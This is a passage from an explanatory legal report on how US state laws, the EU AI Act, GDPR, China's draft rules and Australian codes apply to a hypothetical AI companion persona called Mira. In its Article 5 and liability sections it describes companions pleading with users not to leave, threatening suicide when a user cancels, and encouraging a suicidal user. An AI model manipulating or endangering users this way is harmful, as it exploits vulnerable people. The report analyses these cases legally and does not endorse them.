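The narrow reading follows the grammar more closely, and it is more persuasive in Georgia. The Georgia act puts romance and simulated distress in separate lists that do not mention seeming human. That leaves the sentience claim alongside only one other example, refuting the AI notice, so both can plausibly be about passing for a person.

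Relying on the narrow reading in Georgia would still be risky. The state's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each affected user. If the founders knowingly let Mira tell ten minors every day for 30 days that she was sentient, they would face a maximum penalty of $3 million for 300 violations.

All these rules cover only "explicit" claims. "I am conscious" would probably count as an explicit claim to be sentient, since most people use the two words in much the same way. "I lay awake thinking about you" implies an inner life but doesn't explicitly claim one, so it probably falls outside the sentience example, though it might count as simulated emotional dependence or romance.

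Adults have no similar protection in these four states. An earlier text of Georgia's act, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540* (2026), applied the rule to every user, but the act as passed limits it to minors.

The Washington State Legislature protects adults too, but only from claims to be human and other replies that contradict the AI notice. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) applies almost the same rule to all users, although Tobey and colleagues single out Washington's law as going furthest.

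Neither rule mentions sentience. Mira can say "I am an AI, and I am conscious" without contradicting a notice that says only that she is artificial and not human. "I'm a real woman, and they keep me locked in here" would clearly contradict that notice. "I'm as real as you are" is ambiguous, and a cautious company would filter it out.

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes both states' laws as requiring measures against "false claims of being human or sentient" to minors. That is wrong for Washington, and Oregon's rule on sentience does not contain the word "false". An Oregon plaintiff would therefore not have to prove that Mira isn't conscious, only that the company failed to take reasonable measures to prevent her from claiming to be.

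A second Oregon rule does depend on falsity. For minors, operators must take reasonable measures against any "material misrepresentation" of the companion's identity, capabilities or training data, including when the user asks directly. This comes closer to covering a user who sincerely asks whether the companion is conscious. But consciousness may or may not count as a "capability", and a plaintiff would again have to show that the answer misrepresented something. The plaintiff would have a much easier case if Mira said nobody had told her to claim consciousness, since the card would show otherwise.

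The Colorado General Assembly first considered a bill that let operators disclose that a service was AI when a minor asked whether it was "human or artificially sentient". The enacted law still allows operators to disclose this "responsively", according to a fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). But that disclosure would not answer a teenager who asked whether Mira had feelings.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's SB 243 as more limited and more focused on disclosure than the Oregon and Washington laws. SB 243 has no rule against claims to be sentient. The table assumes that Mira carries a clear AI label and that the company does not try to stop her from saying "I am conscious".

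| State | Claims the operator must try to prevent | Who is protected | If Mira says it to an adult | If Mira says it to a known minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | "Sentient or human" | Minors | No breach | Probably a breach |
| Nebraska | "Sentient or human" | Minors with accounts | No breach | Probably a breach |
| Idaho | "Sentient or human" | Minors with accounts | No breach | Probably a breach |
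| Georgia | "Sentient or a natural person" | Minors | No breach | Arguable |
| Washington | Human | Everyone | No breach | No breach of this rule |
| Connecticut | Human | Everyone | No breach | No breach of this rule |
| California (SB 243) | None | Nobody | No breach | No breach |

All these laws except California's take effect in 2027. They place the duty on the operator, who often did not write the persona's claim to be conscious. A site that runs thousands of user-written character cards would have to check Mira's replies to minors for a claim that an anonymous author wrote into her card.

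### Laws that declare AI non-sentient

Other legislators have tried to settle the matter by definition. Rost counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws, but many of them concern legal personhood (the ability to hold rights and duties) rather than consciousness. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* traces the first to a 2022 Idaho bill that denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities as well as AI. North Dakota and Utah followed, as did Tennessee in April 2026 with a law, listed in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. These laws don't affect whether Mira's claim is true, since a being can have feelings without being a legal person, as few people doubt dogs do.

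Newer bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar anyone from considering them conscious. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* is nearly identical on this point. AI Frontiers reports a similar bill in Wisconsin. Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

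HB 469 would not stop Mira from saying that she is conscious, because it has no rule on what a chatbot may say. It would void any attempt to marry her and hold the owner or user responsible for harm she caused. Labels such as "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by themselves reduce a company's liability, but the bill does not mention advertising an AI as conscious.

The bill could still affect a court case over such an advertisement. The state might argue that the claim is false as a matter of Ohio law, so it needs no expert evidence. The company would reply that a consumer protection case concerns facts and buyers' beliefs, and that a legislature cannot change a fact by defining it. A court might accept either argument. But the state could win more simply by showing that the company had no basis for the claim.

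Representative Claggett, who sponsored the bill, told News From The States that courts must hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". A liability rule would do that without any finding about consciousness. Rost objects that the bills would stay in force without review even if the science changed, and proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. He also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case concerns who may count as a legal person, so a win would not change what Mira may say.

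Tennessee considered a much harsher law. As introduced, SB 1493 would have made it a crime to knowingly train an AI to "act as a sentient human" or develop an emotional relationship with someone. That would have covered the person who fine-tunes Mira, whom the companion laws largely miss, but probably not an author who only writes her card, because writing a card doesn't train an AI. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*, the enacted version only orders a study of AI, due by January 31, 2027.

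### Whether Mira should have to deny it

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made the best-known case against personas like Mira in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He warned against "seemingly conscious AI", his term for systems that show the outward signs of consciousness whether or not they have it. Fluent language, a long memory, a consistent personality and claims about its own experience could together convince many people that a system is conscious. He fears that some of them will become unhealthily attached or lose touch with reality, and that others will campaign for AI rights and distract from the needs of people and animals. He wants developers to leave such features out.

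The harms he describes come from people believing that AI is conscious, so his argument does not require proof that it isn't. But the argument does depend on how many people form that belief, and a user who chose Mira from a page of fictional girlfriends may be harder to convince than he fears. It also gives Mira's founders little reason to change her, since they sell her memory, her personality and her apparent feelings.

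If a legislature went further and required Mira to say, "I am not conscious," the company would be asserting something it cannot prove, just as it does now when Mira says the opposite. The denial is probably true of a role-play model today, but the rule would also apply to later systems for which the evidence might be different. Rost makes this objection to the laws on non-sentience, and it applies at least as strongly to a required denial.

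Oregon and Nebraska require developers to stop a persona from claiming to be conscious, but they don't require the persona to deny it. When a user sincerely asks, Mira could say, "I'm an AI character. My makers wrote that I'm conscious, and they have no evidence that I am." The founders can vouch for all of this without a theory of consciousness. The answer also addresses Suleyman's worry better than a notice that only says Mira is an AI, because it explains where the claim came from.

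### Free speech limits

A ban on Mira's line would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects fiction, including interactive fiction. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale of violent video games to minors. Mira's card is ordinary human writing, so its author has the clearest claim to this protection. The sentences the model generates are harder to defend as speech because no person chose them, and in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined, at an early stage, to treat chatbot output as speech. The founders could answer that they did choose this line.

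Governments have more freedom to require notices than to ban speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have applied a more lenient test to laws that require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they offer. "Mira is an AI" easily meets that description, but "Mira is not conscious" probably does not, because whether an AI can be conscious is disputed. A notice that an AI cannot feel human emotions, like the one Morrison Foerster wrongly attributed to New York's law, would have the same problem.

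A rule that bars a character from saying certain things also restricts speech based on its content. Courts normally uphold such a rule only if it serves a compelling government interest and no less restrictive measure would work as well. On the wide reading, Oregon's rule lets Mira deny being sentient when she talks to a fifteen-year-old but doesn't let her claim to be, so a challenger could also argue that the state favors one viewpoint.

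The state would answer that it has a compelling interest in protecting children and asks only for reasonable measures. The challenger would say that a permanent AI label protects them with less interference. But a child can read the label, believe it, and still think that this AI loves him. The state would still need evidence that such claims harm children. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court found studies insufficient because they showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression.

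This free speech argument is much weaker outside the story. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a state could forbid the founders to advertise Mira as "the first conscious AI girlfriend". It is less clear whether a state could restrict Mira's sincere answer to a paying customer who asks if she is conscious, since the answer describes the product but is given in conversation. If legislators wanted to protect adults as well, a rule limited to advertisements and answers to direct questions would have a better chance in court than one covering every line Mira speaks.

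In *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, the think tank R Street makes a related case against a federal bill that would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. R Street argues that the bill would cut minors off from a great deal of protected speech when less restrictive measures are available, and that its age checks would burden adults too. Only part of this applies to Oregon's rule, which restricts content but still lets minors talk to Mira.

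The constitutional doubts may affect how courts read these statutes even if no court strikes one down. Georgia's act has a clause stating that it does not authorise content moderation that conflicts with the US Constitution, and Colorado's law has a similar clause, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Judges also tend to prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. In Georgia, that would favour the narrow reading, under which Mira may tell a teenager that she is conscious as long as he can see that she is not human.

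## Rules in the European Union, China and Australia

The European Union has no specific rule against a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its AI Act does require Mira's makers to tell users they are talking to an AI, and it bans a narrow class of harmful manipulation. Both rules apply to free and open-source systems, but many hobbyists may still fall outside the Act because they supply nothing commercially. Fewer of them fall outside European data protection law. China has drafted rules aimed at emotional dependence, while Australia's regulator concentrates on children.

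### What has applied since August 2026

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but its rules start on different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of those dates nine days before a large group of rules was due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The Article 5 ban on harmful manipulation |
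| August 2, 2026 | The Article 50 duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI; machine-readable marking of output from new systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking for systems already on the market before August 2; bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed "high-risk" uses, such as emotion recognition |
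| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules and gave existing systems four more months to mark their output, but it kept the deadline for telling users about the AI. Seewa AI, Noé Campo's Paris app, had to tell users about the AI by August 2. Because it was already running, it had until December 2 to mark its output.

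The high-risk rules will rarely affect a persona that only exchanges text. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which doesn't cover Mira guessing from a typed message that a user is sad. If she has a voice mode and the software infers sadness from the user's tone, the company probably runs an emotion recognition system. It must already tell users about the system under Article 50, and it will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027.

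The new bans on sexual images matter if Mira sends pictures of herself. They cover realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person, so the rule on consent doesn't apply to an invented face or a written love scene. A company that models Mira on a real actress is at greater risk. Even if it never intended nude pictures, the ban applies if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures without significant technical changes. If someone gets round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The European Parliament and Council give open-source releases as an example. A developer who cannot reach the copies on other people's computers presumably doesn't have to recall them.

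### The duty to say that Mira is an AI

The current text of Article 50, reproduced in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The provider is roughly the person or company that develops the system and supplies it under their own name, whether or not anyone pays for it.

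That exception resembles California's reasonable-person test, but the European Commission reads it much more strictly. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published in July 2026, list AI companions among the systems covered. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and it would not let a provider rely on it where the public can access the system and the users may include children, elderly people or people who know little about AI. An app that advertises Mira as an AI girlfriend might avoid the notice in California but probably not in the EU.

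The founders could argue that the Commission has gone beyond the text. Article 50 refers to the context of use, and a user who picks Mira from a page headed "AI characters" has little reason to doubt that Mira is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But few small companies would pay for a lawsuit to settle the question when they could add a label. The Commission accepts that a computer-controlled character is obviously an AI in a single-player game that no other human could join. This might cover Mira as a shopkeeper in such a game, but not as a companion in a phone app.

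The notice must reach the user by the first interaction, so a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. The European Commission also considers a vague word such as "assistant", or a technical remark that the service uses LLMs, insufficient. If children may use the app, the notice must suit them too. The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an email as an example of good disclosure, and Campo could copy this for the messages that open with "I miss you".

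One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments, such as with AI companions. It does not set an interval. A company that already shows New York users a reminder every three hours could reasonably do the same in Europe, though nobody has confirmed that this is often enough.

A provider must also make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever a user asks about its nature or seems confused about it. An instruction on Mira's card never to break character therefore puts the company at risk, because she might answer "Are you a real person?" with a story about her childhood. The answer "I'm an AI, and I'm conscious" would meet Article 50's disclosure requirement. Consumer law on unfair practices determines whether the claim to be conscious misleads a customer. That law may also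 require a company selling subscriptions to say before the sale that the companion is an AI, even if this is obvious.

### Marking Mira's words

Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Marking Mira's replies is much harder than showing a label, because they are plain text that anyone can copy.

One method is a statistical watermark. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and it slightly favours one half. Suppose 60% of Mira's tokens come from the favoured half. A 100-token reply would then contain about 60 favoured tokens, while ordinary text of that length would contain about 50, give or take 5. This is weak evidence, because ordinary text will sometimes score as high. In 2,500 tokens, Mira's text would contain about 1,500 favoured tokens,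 while ordinary text would contain about 1,250, give or take 25, and would practically never reach 1,500 by chance. So the watermark can identify a long conversation but not a single short reply.

A small company that buys hosted inference usually can't add such a watermark, since the host chooses the tokens. It could attach a hidden label to the message instead, but the label disappears when someone copies the words. The law requires marking to be effective only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account, so the company has a reasonable defence for text. The defence is weaker for pictures and recorded speech, because the marking tools for those are more mature.

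Open weights make the marking duty hard to enforce. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can run these models locally without any marking, and can remove a mark that a developer has trained into the weights. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops such models, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. The Commission still encourages model developers to build in marking, because it helps small companies that want to comply.

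### What the open-source exemption covers

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. These exceptions remove most of the exemption's benefit for a persona. If the founders publish all of the code for Mira's app under an open licence, they must still provide the AI notice and comply with the ban on manipulation.

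The distinction between an AI system and its components helps hobbyists more. The European Commission accepts that people who publish free and open-source models, tools or data have no obligations under Article 50 if what they publish is not itself an AI system. This covers Mira's fine-tuned weights, which do nothing on their own, if their licence is free and open-source. It probably also covers a front end such as SillyTavern, which does no inference itself. Her character file is only text, not an AI system.

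The position changes if a volunteer combines the parts into a single download that installs the weights, the card and the chat window, so that the user can start talking to Mira right away. The download is then a working AI system intended for conversation, and the volunteer can no longer call it a component. The open-source exemption does not remove the duty to provide a notice. The volunteer's best remaining argument is that they are not in business.

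### When a hobbyist counts as a provider

A person becomes a provider by developing a system and either placing it on the EU market or putting it into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, defines placing a system on the market as making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free.

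So a company that gives Mira away to attract customers is still acting commercially, but a student who shares the persona for fun may not be. According to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, occasional supplies by hobbyists normally do not happen in a business context. Under the guide, whether a supply is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. A student who posts one persona and does nothing more with it has a strong argument that the activity is not commercial, unlike one who runs a free site with 20,000 visitors, updates it every week and shows advertising.

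Her argument has a weak point even without the advertising, because the definition of putting into service does not mention commerce. It covers supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use in the Union. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The student's visitors are not deployers, since they chat with Mira for personal purposes. A regulator would therefore have to argue that running Mira on a website is the student's "own use". One of the Commission's examples is close to her case: an organisation that builds a chatbot and puts it into service under its own name. A court could decide either way.

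The exclusion for personal use in Article 2(10) removes only the duties of deployers, and the European Commission counts any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional. An author who earns a monthly share of a platform's revenue from Mira therefore can't rely on the exclusion.

The Act, read literally, might even cover a woman who builds Mira at home and is its only user. She has developed a system and put it into service for her own use, and Article 2(10) does not remove a provider's duties. She can fairly answer that she did not do so under a name or trademark in any ordinary sense, and that it is obvious to her that Mira is an AI. The marking duty has no exception for obvious cases, but an authority would have little reason to look for unmarked messages on a private computer and no practical way to find them.

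The Act covers developers outside the EU if they supply a system there or if people there use its output. The Commission's view is that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign developer under the Act if they have not released a system there. An American student whose English-language site attracts three Germans can probably rely on this. It would be harder to call German users unforeseeable if the site offered Mira in German.

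### Fine-tuning and the duties of a model provider

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who fine-tunes such a model could in principle take on these duties, but the threshold is very high. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

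A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model with 13 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of Mira's dialogue, or about 100,000 messages, and goes through them three times. Then D is 30 million, and the compute is 6 × 13 billion × 30 million, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10²², which is roughly 14,000 times as much.

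A gaming card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish this fine-tune in about 13 hours but would need 21 years to reach the threshold.

If the hobbyist knows how many tokens the original developer trained the model on, only the token counts need comparing, because N is the same on both sides and cancels out. The fine-tune crosses the line only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, that is about 670 billion tokens of Mira training data. The line is also far away for small models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's eight reference models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A third of the lowest figure is more than 10,000 times the compute of this fine-tune.

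Merging two models takes far less compute again, so someone could produce a persona very different from either parent without approaching the threshold.

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But compute doesn't measure a change's effect. A fine-tune that uses little compute can remove most of a model's safeguards, and Tse and colleagues warn that one such version can then spread to many users. Still, a lower threshold would do little about Mira. Thousands of hobbyists would have to write documentation about training data, which wouldn't cover what she says to a lonely user. Even a fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, not the whole model.

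The European Commission says a company that retrains an existing chatbot and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, no matter how far below the compute threshold its training falls. Mira's founders must therefore give the AI notice whether they trained her for 13 hours or only wrote a card.

### Harmful manipulation under Article 5

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some AI systems outright, and two of its bans could apply to an AI companion. The first covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic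 situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Mira's ordinary farewell plea would not meet the harm test, because in the farewell experiment such a plea kept people less than half a minute longer, which is too little to count as significant harm. The case would be different if the company wrote into her card that she should threaten suicide whenever a user cancels, and a man with severe depression spent his rent money to keep her alive. The company would then have chosen a technique that impaired his judgement and caused foreseeable harm.

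The Commission also published guidance on Article 5 in 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". A character who says she enjoyed the conversation and hopes to see the user tomorrow surely does not go beyond that.

If Mira learned the suicide threat from romantic fiction and nobody asked for it, the founders could also rely on the word "purposefully" and say they had no such purpose. A regulator would answer that intent cannot be decisive, because Article 5 covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The founders' defence is much weaker once a user has complained and they have left Mira unchanged.

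The second ban is easier to use in cases involving children because it does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique. A regulator would have to show that Mira exploited a fifteen-year-old's age in a way likely to cause significant harm, for example by encouraging the child to stop eating. Article 5 has a harm requirement that Washington's list of manipulative techniques lacks, but it also protects adults. It does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, and it is doubtful that loneliness counts as a "specific social situation".

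Article 5 applies to AI systems, so it has the same gap as Article 50. Someone who publishes only the weights of a model trained to threaten suicide has probably not supplied an AI system. Someone who builds an app from those weights has supplied one, but Article 2(10) exempts a person who runs them only for personal use from a deployer's duties.

### Fines for a very small company

A breach of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and a breach of Article 5 up to €35 million or 7%. Large companies face whichever figure is higher, and small and medium-sized enterprises whichever is lower. On Seewa AI's revenue of about $1,200 a year, Campo would pay at most $36 for a missing notice and $84 for prohibited manipulation.

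The lower ceiling applies to enterprises, and a student with no business may not count as one, so in theory she could be fined up to the full €15 million. But any fine has to be proportionate, and she also has the best argument that the Act doesn't apply to her at all.

For a company of Seewa's size, an order to take the app off the market would matter far more than a fine. National market surveillance authorities can make such orders under EU product rules. They would normally handle Mira's case, because the EU's AI Office mainly supervises systems whose maker also provides the underlying model. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the Act, including a user, can complain to the national authorities.

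### The Replika case and data protection

Companion apps collect unusually intimate information, which brings them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

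The Garante found that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. The GDPR requires a legal basis, such as the user's consent or the need to perform a contract, for each use of personal data. The Garante also found Luka's privacy policy inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors but had no way to check users' ages, and the Garante found faults in the age-check system Luka introduced later. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

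These findings concerned paperwork and age checks, which a regulator can verify without judging whether Replika's characters manipulated anyone or claimed to have feelings. That makes data protection law a practical tool against small companies too. The GDPR does not exempt small firms from the duties at issue in this case, and it applies to foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU.

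Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR sets no lower cap on fines for small companies. Fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because Campo reads chats that he promised were private, the French authority could ask whether he had informed people honestly, and whether he had a valid basis for reading messages about their health or sex lives, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other data. Any fine would have to be proportionate, but it could be more than a few dollars.

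The GDPR does not apply to private local use because its household exemption covers purely personal activities. If a user tells Mira about her sister Ana's illness and the software saves a note on the user's computer, the user needs no legal basis for keeping it. The exemption does not extend to the companies she relies on, so if she connects Mira to a hosted model, the host is responsible for what it does with Ana's medical details.

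The household exemption in data protection law no longer applies once someone publishes personal data to everyone. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a woman who described her colleagues on a public web page could not rely on the exemption in the earlier data protection law. Someone who bases Mira's card on a former girlfriend, with her name, job and habits, and posts it on a sharing site is in much the same position. The card is only text and falls outside the AI Act, but it contains her personal data.

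### China's rules on human-like AI

China already regulates generative AI offered to its public. Özcan and colleagues explain that its 2023 interim measures apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and user rights. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures specifically for AI companions. It invited comments until January 25, 2026, and any final text may differ in its details.

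The draft covers AI services that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating, and that interact emotionally with people in China through text, images, audio or video. Mira fits this description almost perfectly. Coverage does not depend on whether she remembers users or starts conversations, so the disputes over Oregon's definition would not arise.

Providers would have to tell users prominently that they are talking to an AI, and remind them when they first use the service, log in again or show signs of excessive dependence. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a break. Providers could not design a service with the goal of replacing human contact or inducing dependence. If a user asked to leave, by button or by typing it, the service would have to stop promptly and could not obstruct the exit. That rule would apply directly to Mira's pleading, whether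 the user is an adult or a child, and no one would need to prove harm or deception.

Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when they detected extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Two founders could easily add the break reminder, but they could not have someone ready to take over conversations at any hour. Constantly measuring users' emotional state would also mean collecting the kind of data that European privacy law tries to limit.

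The draft would require a security assessment when a company launches a human-like service and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Small companies would therefore need an assessment even if they never reached those thresholds. App stores would have to check that developers had completed the assessment.

The draft applies to services for the public, so it would not cover a person running Mira alone at home. It would probably also not cover a Chinese developer who only publishes the model weights Mira runs on. Several of the models hobbyists use most come from China, but the draft would not make their developers responsible for a Mira that someone else runs in Ohio.

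### Australia's notices and codes

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has questioned companion services much smaller than those in the American investigations. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring each to explain how it protected children from sexual content and from encouragement of self-harm. A company that does not answer can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

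Chub AI, one of the recipients, is much smaller than Character.AI and began as a place for hobbyists to share character cards. Its notice shows that a regulator will sometimes look beyond the largest platforms. Such a notice is only a demand for information, and receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

Six days after the notices, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 worldwide. The Australian notice may have contributed to this decision, but the company was also facing lawsuits from American families.

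Industry codes impose the more lasting duties. Industry bodies draft them, and they bind the whole industry once the Commissioner registers them. Codes registered in September 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 9, 2026. Services that could expose children to sexual or self-harm material must check users' ages and keep minors away from it. The penalty for a breach can reach A$49.5 million. The codes do not address whether Mira says she is conscious, and adults may still have explicit conversations with her.

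Australia also goes further than the EU by placing duties on platforms that distribute AI models, under a separate standard in force since December 2024. The standard concerns the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. After the Commissioner raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce those risks. The standard would not require the site to remove a persona like Mira that only begs users to stay.

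### Mira's five forms under each regime

The table applies if the hosted app is a business with users in each place. The column for China is based on the December 2025 draft.

| Form of Mira | EU AI Act notice | EU data protection | China's draft | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character file: its author | Outside; a text is not an AI system | Outside, unless it describes a real person | Outside | Probably outside; the sharing site may have duties |
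| Fine-tuned model: whoever posts the weights | Outside if free and open-source | Arguable if the training chats came from real people | Probably outside | The repository has duties about illegal material |
| Chat front end: its developers | Probably outside, unless they bundle it with a model | Outside if they receive no user data | Arguable | Arguable |
| Hosted app: the company | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
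| Private local use: the user | Outside in practice | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The founders of a hosted app can avoid most of the foreign rules by blocking users from those countries. This takes little work because software can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address. A small company may prefer blocking to writing age checks for Australia. Users can get round the block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from somewhere else. They can also download Mira's card and run her on their own model, which moves them from the fourth row of the table to the fifth.

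## Liability after a user is harmed

Most of the rules so far let a regulator fine a company or order it to change. A person harmed by Mira usually wants compensation and has to sue to get it. In the United States, such suits rest mainly on negligence and product liability, two bodies of state law that long predate chatbots.

### What an injured user has to prove

Suppose a 19-year-old tells Mira that he wants to die, she answers that they could then be together, and he injures himself badly. To win in negligence, he must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused an injury that the law compensates. Such claims have often failed on causation, because courts traditionally treated self-harm as the injured person's own act, which broke the link to anyone else's carelessness. Many courts now ask whether the defendant should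 have foreseen the self-harm. A company legally required to maintain a suicide protocol would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the seller was. Depending on the state, a design can be defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Strict liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing such products, so a student who gives Mira away as a hobby can normally be liable only for negligence.

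The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many courts follow, has a separate rule for component makers. They are liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if they took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration created the defect. A mill that sells sound steel is therefore not liable when a customer builds a bad ladder from it, unless the mill helped design the ladder.

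### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, that October. According to her complaint, he spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his ordinary life, and told one of them about his suicidal thoughts. Shortly before he died, that character urged him to come home to her.

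Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed, that the company failed to warn of its dangers, and that it was negligent and deceptive. She also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had earlier worked on conversational AI. She alleged that Google had supplied a component and knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, though she dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death. She accepted that Character Technologies owed users a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

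She also held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under this distinction, the injured man in a case about Mira could argue that the app was defective because it had no way to detect suicidal messages. His product claim would be weaker if he complained only that Mira said she was conscious and loved him.

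The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Judge Conway allowed it to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. She left the question open for later in the case.

The court let the claims against Google proceed too. Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its technology into Character.AI, which fits the second branch of the component rule. She had also alleged that Google knew of the dangers and still provided computing services the company depended on.

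No jury or appeals court tested these rulings. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed "in principle" to settle several cases, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Other judges may follow Judge Conway's reasoning, but they do not have to. More cases will test that reasoning, partly because many law firms are building practices around AI suicide claims, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes.

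### Whom a user of Mira could sue

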